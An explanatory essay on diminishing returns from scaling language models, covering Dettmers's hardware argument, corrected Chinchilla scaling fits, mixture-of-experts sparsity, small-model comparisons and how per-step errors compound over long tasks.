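# Diminishing returns from larger AI models, and whether the Transformer is close to the most efficient design that hardware allows

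## The argument and the concepts it rests on

Large language models are programs that predict text. For most of the 2020s, their developers improved them mainly by scaling, which means giving a model more adjustable numbers, training it on more text, and using more arithmetic to train it. The returns diminish, because each increase in scale reduces prediction error by less than an equal increase did before. For years this hardly slowed the field, because chips did more work per dollar, programmers learned to store numbers in fewer bits, software came closer to the speed that the chips allow, and researchers refined the models' design. Some researchers now argue that all these improvements are running out together. Almost every leading model is based on the Transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017, so the dispute is partly about whether a much better design remains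 to be found.

Many people doubt scaling, but for different reasons. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), the news site Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling was about to stop working, but it quoted two prominent doubters. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, thinks that larger language models alone will never reach human-level AI, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field has returned to an "age of research". Their doubts are about what a larger model can learn. Tim Dettmers, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on low-precision arithmetic, accepts that larger models are better but argues that physics will soon make them unaffordable.

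### Parameters, loss and compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters (also called weights), which are numbers set during training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. The training program runs the model on a passage, compares its prediction with the token that actually followed, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The parameters stay fixed when the finished model runs.

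The loss is the average error of these predictions, measured in nats. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, averaged over text that the model did not see in training. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Real text is partly unpredictable, so even the best possible model would have a loss above zero. Researchers call the part of a model's loss above that minimum the reducible loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) calls the loss log-perplexity and reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and less than 0.8 for the company's recent models. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements like these, that gives the loss as a function of parameters, training data or compute.

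Compute means the number of additions and multiplications (FLOP) that training or running a model takes. The textbook chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives a rule of thumb for it. Running a model costs about 2 operations per parameter per token, because each parameter multiplies one number and the product then joins a sum. Training costs about 6. Two of them make the prediction, and the other four work out how the error depends on each parameter and on each intermediate result. Hence

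training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 16 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text takes about 10^23 operations. Once trained, the model uses about 32 billion operations for every token it reads or writes. Doubling both the parameters and the text quadruples the number of operations needed for training.

### The chip and its memory

Most of this arithmetic runs on GPUs, chips that perform many thousands of multiplications at once, or on similar processors such as Google's TPUs. A GPU keeps the model's parameters in memory separate from its arithmetic units and must fetch them before multiplying. According to *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues, 2025), a chip rated at 500 trillion operations a second can easily manage only a tenth of that if moving parameters slows it down.

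Whether arithmetic or memory is the bottleneck depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs per byte it fetches. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with N rows each takes operations in proportion to N³ but data in proportion to N², so larger multiplications do more operations per byte and can keep the arithmetic units busy. Writing a reply for a single user is close to the worst case. For each new token, the chip fetches every parameter it needs, at two bytes each in 16-bit format, and does two operations with each, or one operation per byte. Companies that run models therefore answer many users in one batch, so that the chip does more operations with each parameter it fetches.

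Precision is the number of bits a program uses to store or multiply each number. Lowering it eases the same bottleneck because there are fewer bytes to move. Dettmers (2026), in *dlab Open Source Week*, describes running Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, at 1.5 bits per parameter. At that precision the parameters take up less than 7 gigabytes, compared with 70 gigabytes at 16 bits.

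### What a Transformer layer does

A Transformer is a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token is represented by a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer changes that list in two steps. The first step, attention, adds information from other tokens. The layer scores how well the current token matches each earlier one, then sums information from the earlier tokens, weighted by those scores. In a sentence about a dog and its bowl, attention can add information about the dog to the list for "its". The second step, the feed-forward block, processes each token's list separately.

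Most of the parameters are in the feed-forward blocks. In a 64-layer example from How To Scale Your Model, attention has a quarter of them. Attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, which is the usual complaint against the Transformer. But in a large model that represents each token as a list of about 8,000 numbers, these comparisons take more arithmetic than the rest of training only when a text is longer than roughly 64,000 tokens.

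The key-value cache stores a record of earlier tokens, which attention reads each time the model writes a new one. In the 64-layer example, the cache grows by 512 kilobytes per token. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer and sends each token through only a few, so its total parameters far exceed its active ones. The Qwen model is a mixture of experts, with about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters active at a time.

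### Dettmers's chain of premises

On 10 December 2025 Dettmers published *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay that argues against expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can do. Its engineering argument, which consists of four premises and an inference, can be judged separately from that larger conclusion.

1. Moving data costs more than arithmetic. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper, but the cost of moving data rises, in his account, with the square of the distance. That is why a chip's larger caches (stores of data on the chip itself) are slower than its smaller ones, although they use the same technology. A manufacturer could easily fit far more arithmetic onto a chip, and the memory could not keep it supplied.
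2. Linear progress needs exponential resources. Equal steps forward cost ever larger multiples. Physical resources get in each other's way as people pool them, and new ideas in a mature field overlap with old ones, so each adds less.
3. GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018. What came afterwards was a series of features that a manufacturer can add only once: 16-bit precision, Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply small tables of numbers in one go), high-bandwidth memory, circuits that fetch data in the background, 8-bit precision and 4-bit precision. Better ways of linking chips within a rack or data center will run out in 2026 or 2027.
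4. The Transformer is "close to physically optimal". Useful processing has to compute on local information and to pool distant information, and the Transformer combines the simplest ways of doing both. Research may still improve the pooling, with diminishing returns.
5. Therefore perhaps one or two years of scaling remain.

Dettmers's 2023 guide to buying GPUs illustrates the premise about data movement with a simplified example. A chip without Tensor Cores multiplies two small tables in 504 clock cycles, and a chip with them needs 235. The multiplication itself takes one of those 235 cycles and moving data takes the rest, so faster multiplication could save at most one more cycle. However, a chip can hide part of the delay by fetching the next block of data while it works on the current one, which brings the total in this example down to 200.

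His second premise is looser. He refers to studies of progress in many fields without naming any, and relies on the example of particle physics, where increasingly expensive experiments have failed to fix the standard theory. But his argument requires only the narrower claim that each added unit of compute reduces a language model's loss by less than the one before, which the scaling laws support. He writes "I believe in scaling laws", but disputes that anyone can keep paying to scale.

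Suppose each equal step of improvement takes ten times as much compute as the last. If the price of compute also falls tenfold between steps, every step costs the same. If the price stops falling, each step costs ten times as much as the one before. Dettmers believes the field has moved from the first situation to the second, because GPUs used to improve fast enough to offset the exponential growth in compute and no longer do.

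The forecast fails if even one of the escape routes stays open and yields large enough gains. So it matters a good deal whether a gain is one-off, and so has a fixed ceiling, or can be repeated. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 halves the number of bits twice, and only two more halvings remain before a single bit. But a series of unrelated one-off gains can look just like steady progress as long as somebody keeps finding the next one, and Dettmers's list of GPU features is such a series. The premise about GPUs is therefore a forecast that the list is complete. His result at 1.5 bits complicates the forecast without quite contradicting it, because it concerns running an already trained model, and the essay had allowed for further savings in memory at the expense of computational efficiency.

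Dettmers gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years", and by early December 2026 the first of them was almost over. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a span that includes the period up to Dettmers's essay, and as falling steeply in 2026. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. If the drop is real, progress has not stalled so far. It is harder to tell whether progress has stayed affordable, because OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026). The role of research counts against Dettmers, but he would expect such investment shortly before the money ran out.

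### Fu's reply

The best-known answer came within days from Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego who also leads work at Together AI on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that current chips can do much more, because leading training runs often reach a utilization (the share of a chip's rated arithmetic speed that goes into useful model operations) of only about 20%. He thinks designing software and hardware more closely together could recover much of the rest. He adds that today's models lag behind the available hardware, since they were trained on older chips and don't yet reflect the largest new clusters.

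Dettmers and Fu can draw opposite conclusions from the same idle chip. Dettmers stresses the separation of memory from arithmetic, including in their joint appearance on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). On that view, arithmetic units should be expected to sit idle when memory cannot supply data fast enough. Fu sees the idle units as spare capacity. Deciding between these views would require knowing how much of the idle time programmers can recover and how much the memory makes unavoidable.

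### Three meanings of "near the optimum"

Fu's figures are more relevant to chips and software than to the premise about the Transformer. That premise is the hardest of the four to define, because "close to physically optimal" could mean any of three things.

The claim that the Transformer is close to the most efficient design could mean that no other design reaches the same loss in less computing time on the chips developers can buy today. Researchers can test this by training rival designs side by side for the same computing time. A win for the Transformer would still be hard to interpret. Austin and colleagues explain that chip designers have to predict, often two to three years ahead, what algorithms will look like when their chips arrive. Large matrix multiplication has been the safe choice, so a design that needs other operations starts at a disadvantage that has little to do with physical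 limits.

The word "physically" suggests a much stronger claim, that no design would be more efficient even on a chip made for it. Experiments cannot settle that, since most of those chips do not exist. Proving it would require calculating, from the resources needed to move data, the minimum that any predictor needs to reach a given loss. The essay has no such calculation. Useful processing may well need both local computation and the pooling of distant information, but that does not determine how much pooling a good predictor needs or how many bytes it has to move.

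Another factor is the rate at which loss falls as compute grows. Suppose that a new design reaches every level of loss with a third of the compute, which researchers would call a compute-equivalent gain of three. If the factor is the same at every scale, the gain is a one-off. The developer saves two thirds of the computing bill, but each further improvement still requires compute to grow by the same multiple as before. Suppose instead that the gain is twofold at 10^22 operations, fourfold at 10^24 and eightfold at 10^26. The advantage then grows with scale, and the exponential in Dettmers's second premise becomes less steep. His conclusion requires that no such design appears soon. The time and energy needed to move data across a chip have little bearing on whether one will, because how much a model learns from each operation depends on statistics as well as hardware.

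Dettmers relies on his view of ideas for this last meaning. State-space models, which replace the growing record of earlier tokens with a summary of fixed size, look very different from attention, but he sees them as another answer to the same problem and expects very little from any such change. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects more from a new architecture. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes him as expecting one that would bring as large a gain as the Transformer did over the LSTM, the design that dominated language modeling before it, though Altman did not claim to have found it.

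## How much each added parameter lowers a model's error

Whether the field needs the kind of breakthrough Altman expects depends partly on how much developers can still gain by making present models larger. The usual way to estimate this is a formula with three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss in nats, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. A/N^a is the loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the loss from training on too little text. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and choosing the values that best match the measured losses.

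The exponents a and b matter most in the long run because they determine how fast each term shrinks. Measured values of a are about a third, so doubling the parameters reduces the parameter term by only about a fifth. If a were 1, doubling them would halve it.

All five constants depend on the text used and how it is split into tokens. OpenAI's recent losses of less than 0.8 were measured on different text, so they can be below the floor of about 1.8 in the example that follows.

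### From Kaplan to the corrected fit

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential scaling laws for language models in 2020. They advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on a larger model and much less on more text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they had extrapolated from the early part of training, before the losses settled, which biased the result toward large models with short training. Whether they counted the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, also affected the result. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced the gap between Kaplan's results and later ones by leaving out or including these parameters. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, two of the largest models of that period, were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter.

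Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and on four times as much text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb.

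Their fitted formula, oddly, did not agree with their own rule. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the color of its dot, and found that the formula fitted them badly. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run, and a wrong setting had stopped their fitting program before it reached the best values. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained

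L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

which brings the best ratio back to about 20. So the mistake was in the curve fitting, and the practical advice survived it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later perturbed the original analysis in several ways and reached the same verdict on the advice.

### What doubling a model gains

For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected fit gives a parameter term of 0.081 nats and a data term of 0.075. Adding the floor of 1.817 gives a loss of 1.974, of which more parameters and data could remove at most 0.157.

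Doubling the parameters while training on the same text lowers the loss by 0.017 nats. The next doubling lowers it by 0.014 and the one after that by 0.011. The total reduction from any number of doublings can't exceed 0.081 nats, because adding parameters doesn't change the data term. Doubling the text while keeping the model the same size would also lower the loss by about 0.017 nats.

The formula also explains why Gopher did worse than Chinchilla. A model with four times Chinchilla's parameters and a quarter of its text has a smaller parameter term (0.050) but a much larger data term (0.125), so its error is 0.018 nats higher for the same compute. Developers could gain from correcting the ratio of parameters to text only once.

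These third decimals illustrate the formula better than they predict any real model. Adding the two terms together assumes that extra parameters help equally whether the model has read a little text or a lot. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this at Meta against hundreds of training runs and found that extra parameters help more when text is plentiful. Their alternative raises the sum of the two terms to a power k:

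L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

They then predicted the losses of models larger than any they had used for fitting, on two sets of runs. The additive formula's predictions were off by 2.5% and 5.2% of the loss, and the new formula's by 2.3% and 0.7%. An error of 2.5% on a loss near 2 is about 0.05 nats, which is three times the gain from doubling Chinchilla's parameters. The two formulas also give different values for the best ratio of text to parameters, and these differ by a factor of 100 at the largest scales. Returns diminish under both formulas, and the reducible loss still follows a power law in compute when k differs from 1.

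### Half the reducible loss for 49 times the compute

Doubling only the parameters is a poor way to spend a budget, so a fairer test lets the developer choose the best mix. Training takes about 6ND operations. With the budget fixed, 1% more parameters means 1% less text. The extra parameters lower the loss in proportion to a × A/N^a, and the lost text raises it in proportion to b × B/D^b. The best mix is where these are equal:

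a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

For Chinchilla the two sides are 0.028 and 0.028, so the model was almost exactly on the optimal path.

Along that path the parameter term and the data term stay in the same ratio, so halving the reducible loss means halving both. Halving the parameter term takes 2^(1/a), or 7.3, times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/b), or 6.7, times as much text. Compute is proportional to parameters times text, so halving the reducible loss takes 7.3 × 6.7, or about 49, times as much compute. The reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −ab/(a + b), which is −0.178 here. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also gives this formula. Tenfold compute removes about a third of the reducible loss.

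| | Compute (operations) | Parameters | Training tokens | Reducible loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 |
| One halving | 2.9 × 10^25 | 510 billion | 9.3 trillion | 0.078 |
| Two halvings | 1.4 × 10^27 | 3.8 trillion | 62 trillion | 0.039 |
| Three halvings | 6.8 × 10^28 | 28 trillion | 410 trillion | 0.020 |

The figure of 49 is uncertain. Moving both exponents by one standard error gives anything from 40 to 61, and Hoffmann's uncorrected exponents give 88. Most of the table also extrapolates far beyond the models used in the fit, which had at most about 16 billion parameters.

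Dettmers's claim that linear progress needs exponential resources is exactly right if each step halves the remaining reducible loss, because each halving multiplies the required compute by 49. If each step lowers the loss by a fixed number of nats, the claim is too optimistic. Starting from Chinchilla, lowering the loss by 0.05 nats takes about 9 times the compute. The next 0.05 multiplies that by 35, and the third multiplies it again by more than 150,000. A fourth reduction of 0.05 is impossible, because less than 0.01 nats of reducible loss would remain.

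Toby Ord draws a harsher conclusion in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor, and he regards such exponential demands as typical of brute force, which tries every possible solution. His numbers are consistent with the corrected fit, in which a 70-fold increase cuts the reducible loss by slightly more than half. But the comparison with brute force seems overdone. Halving the sampling error of an opinion poll takes four times as many respondents, and the next halving takes four times as many again, yet polling isn't usually considered a brute-force method. Language models follow the same kind of law with a much worse exponent, so halving their reducible loss takes 49 times as much compute. That exponent is measured, though, and could in principle be different.

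### Where the exponents may come from

If the combined exponent rose from 0.178 to 0.25, halving the reducible loss would take 16 times the compute, and Dettmers's forecast would look much weaker. So it would be useful to know what sets the exponent, but researchers have several explanations and don't agree on one.

The most popular explanation starts from the data. A few words are very common and a huge number are rare, with frequency falling as a power of rank. If the patterns a model has to learn are distributed in the same way, and the model learns the common ones first, then each increase in size adds rarer patterns, which lower the average loss less. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay that draws on practical experience of training models, compares this to a telescope, with parameters as the aperture and training as the exposure time. Increasing either can bring out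 fainter detail.

Another explanation is based on the data's intrinsic dimension d, the number of independent ways in which the data can vary. A model has to cover the space of possible data with patches, and halving their width takes 2^d times as many. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a bound on the error that falls with the number of training examples n as n^(−2s/(2s + d)), where s measures how smooth the function to be learned is. With s = 1, the bound falls as n^(−0.4) for three dimensions but only as n^(−0.09) for 20, so halving it in 20 dimensions would take about 2,000 times as many examples.

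Barkeshli and colleagues found that the loss can follow a power law even when the data contains none, which challenges the popular explanation. They trained two-layer Transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by some 50,000 random links. Neither the network nor the walks contain a power law, yet the loss fell as one, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. They then trained on real text and on a series of simplified imitations of it. The exponent for parameters changed steadily with the complexity of the data, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5, so the data does affect how steep the curve is. They also warn that leaving the floor out of the formula can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

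None of this shows that a better exponent is achievable. If the intrinsic dimension of text sets the exponent, a new architecture would mostly shrink the constants A and B, a one-off gain.

### Total and active parameters

A single parameter count, N, is enough to describe the size of a dense model, because every parameter takes part in every prediction. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each prediction. Training compute depends on these active parameters, so the total can grow with almost no extra arithmetic. We therefore have to ask separately how much the error falls when the active count grows and when the total grows.

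Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, studied this at Apple by varying the sparsity S, the share of experts that sit idle for each token. At a fixed compute budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best of them had more parameters in total and fewer active ones, and because each token was cheaper to process, the same budget covered more text. The benefit did not fade as the budgets grew. Their scaling law adds two terms to the usual formula:

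L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

Here N is the total number of parameters, α and β are the exponents called a and b above, and 1 − S is roughly the share of parameters that is active. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) explains that the term with c penalizes high sparsity and the term with d ties sparsity to model size. A model with a given total can be too sparse, since a small model may have too few active parameters. Above a certain total, the best sparsity approaches 1.

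Taken literally, this would mean adding idle parameters forever. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) shows how hardware prevents this. Its scaling law, fitted at Amazon on models with up to 79 billion total parameters, also has no best sparsity when only arithmetic is counted. The loss kept falling up to the edge of the data, at a sparsity of 0.985, where about one parameter in 67 is active. Sarkar and colleagues then fixed the hardware at four servers of Nvidia B200 chips for five days. Very sparse models use such a cluster inefficiently because the chips must store far more parameters and keep sending tokens to experts on other chips. Above a sparsity of about 0.96, or one active parameter in 25, the cluster could not complete the planned arithmetic in five days. When they gave each model only as much text as the cluster could process in that time, the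 best sparsity was below 0.985, and the loss there was 0.031 nats lower than at 0.985.

This is good evidence for Dettmers's premise about data movement. In a mixture of experts, memory and communication limit the number of parameters long before arithmetic does. The limit therefore depends on the cluster, and one with more memory and faster links could make use of a sparser model.

Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss, perhaps because they do less computation per token. On the other kinds of test, models with the same loss performed similarly. Theory does not yet explain why idle parameters help as much as they do. In the bound from *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, the error from limited size depends only on active parameters, and extra experts slightly raise the bound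 because the model must choose among them. An upper bound can be loose, so this does not contradict the experiments.

### Why developers held back on size

For several years the largest models grew, from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, but then the leading models shrank. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated from prices and response speeds that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. These are rough guesses, since the companies do not publish parameter counts, but the direction was fairly clear. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o.

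Erdil's main explanation is the cost of serving users. The 49-fold path minimizes only the cost of training, but a company with millions of customers also pays for every parameter each time the model writes a token. The company can lower its total cost by "overtraining", which means training a smaller model on more text than it would get under the 20-to-1 rule.

According to the corrected fit, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's, reaches the same loss if it is trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training then takes 30% more compute, but serving each token takes half as much, so the smaller model uses less compute overall after serving about 2.5 trillion tokens. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size needs 29 trillion training tokens and five times Chinchilla's training compute. A model an eighth of Chinchilla's size can never reach the same loss, because its parameter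 term alone is larger than Chinchilla's whole reducible loss.

Erdil gives other reasons why models shrank, including the change from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's, which he calls a one-time effect. Another is that models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes cheap tokens more valuable. He did not expect models to keep shrinking, because better chips make larger ones affordable to run. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4.

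Chips for training were scarce as well. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 10^27 operations, close to the second halving in the table, would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months in 2025. The company needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Training models to reason also offered comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost, which helps explain why OpenAI did not follow GPT-4.5 with a larger model. The article calls this a pause, and Josh You did not expect a run of 10^27 operations before 2027.

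Text is harder to buy than chips. The first halving in the table needs 9 trillion tokens, the second 62 trillion and the third 410 trillion. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that natural text will run out around 2029, at about the time funding can no longer sustain the present growth of compute. Sparsity makes the shortage worse, because the best sparse model for a given budget trains on more text than a dense one. If the supply of useful text stopped growing, developers would face the limit in the first worked example, where adding parameters can never lower the error by more than the parameter term. Synthetic text, written by models, may postpone that, but the formula has no term for its quality and so cannot be used to predict by how much.

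### Do smaller models beat larger ones?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist formerly at the AI company Cohere, thinks the emphasis on size was misguided. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between compute and performance has become highly uncertain and that small models now routinely outperform much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters.

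Hooker had already made much of this argument in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. More and more of the models above 13 billion parameters scored lower than the best model below that size. She credits cleaner data and better training methods, such as fine-tuning models to follow instructions. She argues that better methods determine how much a developer gets from each unit of compute, and that scaling became popular partly because it is safe to propose in a quarterly plan. Hooker now has a commercial stake in being right. Fortune (2026) describes her company, Adaption Labs, as a significant bet against the industry's faith in scale.

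Her examples are real, but they compare models from different years, with different data and training methods. They show that training has improved, but not what would happen if someone trained a larger model equally well. According to the formula, a model with 8 billion parameters has a parameter term of 0.173 nats, so on Chinchilla's text it could not match Chinchilla however long it trained. If a model of that size beats one more than 20 times larger, the difference must come largely from the text, the quality of the training or the choice of test.

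*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* points mainly to the training text to explain how tiny models can surpass much larger, older ones even though scaling still works. A model trained on an unfiltered sample of the web learns forum styles and celebrity gossip long before it learns much mathematics, because the sample contains more gossip. If developers fill the training set with mathematics and code, a far smaller model can learn those skills. The essay acknowledges that much of this is a practitioner's impression.

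Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested Hooker's claim in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They combined results from about 5,000 models on the leaderboard with more than 2,000 new evaluations, and estimated the score that only the top 2% of models of a given size exceed. For models with 13 billion parameters, that score rose from 0.03 to 0.94 over the period on a set of hard mathematics problems. On MMLU-Pro, which tests mostly knowledge, it rose from 0.15 to 0.52, and larger models kept a clear lead. Hooker's claim therefore largely holds for mathematics but not for knowledge, presumably because storing knowledge takes parameters.

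The same analysis has another result that is less favorable to her argument. Small models improved enormously, but by Zhang and colleagues' measure, the advantage of a larger model over a smaller one was greater at the end of the period than at the beginning, on both tests. When they grouped models by training compute instead of parameters, the best attainable scores stayed nearly constant from one release period to the next on four of six tests, with mathematics the main exception. Part of the improvement in small models may therefore come from overtraining, since training a small model on a great deal of text takes a lot of compute.

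Small models also sometimes depend on large ones. In distillation, one of the techniques Hooker credits, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, which somebody must first pay to train. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably owed some of their quality to distillation.

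## Whether smaller gains in prediction mean smaller gains in ability

The formulas above give the returns from scaling in nats, but a lower loss matters to users only if it makes a model more useful. A developer who uses 49 times as much compute to halve the reducible loss wants to know what the new model can do that the old one couldn't. As the loss approaches its floor, ability might level off too, keep rising steadily, or even rise faster.

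### How small errors add up over long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that tests made up of short questions hide much of the benefit of better models. Suppose that a task has many steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the whole task. The model then completes t steps with probability p^t. To find the length of task that it completes with probability s, set p^t equal to s and solve for t:

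t = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

A model with 99.9% accuracy per step scores only slightly higher on a short test than one with 99%, but it can complete tasks ten times as long. When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. LeCun and other critics of language models have used the same arithmetic to argue that errors must eventually make a model fail at any long task. That's true for any fixed p below 1, but the argument doesn't address how quickly the achievable length grows as p improves.

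Sinha and colleagues also use the formula to calculate the per-step accuracy a model needs for its task length to keep doubling. It needs 50% for one step, 71% for two, 84% for four, 92% for eight and 96% for sixteen. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last, so a chart of accuracy can flatten while task length grows exponentially.

Long tasks still take a lot of compute, however. Suppose that the error rate per step is proportional to the reducible loss, which is the simplest guess, though nobody has established it. Doubling the task length would then take the same 49 times the compute, and tenfold compute would lengthen tasks by only about half. Actual progress has been much faster. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a programming task would take a human and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length doubled about every seven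 months from 2019 to 2025. If the simple guess were right, a developer relying on scale alone would have needed about 800 times more compute every year to match that pace. Either errors fall much faster than loss does, or something besides scale was reducing them.

### An experiment with running totals

The formula assumes that p stays constant during a task and that a model never repairs a mistake. To test the first assumption, Sinha and colleagues designed a long task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without writing out any reasoning.

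All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn, much lower than its first-turn accuracy, would give about the same result. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller models that were just as good at a single step, and the benefit of size did not appear to diminish. But Sinha and colleagues tested at most four sizes per family, too few to fit a scaling law.

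Accuracy could have declined because the models had more text to read, or because that text contained their own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's previous answers with invented ones, so that they could control the share of errors. Even with no errors in the record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a program trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

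Making the models larger did not fix self-conditioning and, if anything, made it worse. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have the problem, and they could do many more additions in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

So the formula was too optimistic for the models that answered directly. It can also be too pessimistic, because a model that writes software can run tests and undo its mistakes. The steps of a real project also vary in difficulty, and a model that cannot do one of them will not finish, however reliably it does the rest. The experiment shows that a short test can miss a real advantage of larger models, but how well they keep a running total is a poor guide to how much longer their projects could be.

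### Four years of loss at OpenAI

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, which makes it possible to compare prediction with ability over four years. Pretraining is the initial training on a large body of text, the stage that the scaling laws describe. Every model predicted the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data.

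In four years, the loss of OpenAI's models fell from 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a 2026 model. The three models gave the correct next token an average probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively (geometric mean). These small differences compound over a passage. Over 100 tokens, the gap of 0.15 nats between GPT-4 and the 2026 model adds up to 15 nats, so the newer model assigns the actual passage a probability about three million times higher.

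Pachocki matches these levels with abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Models below 0.8 showed what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and it began to get groundbreaking results one after another when it switched to the model at 0.76. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, guesses that this model or a close relative solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

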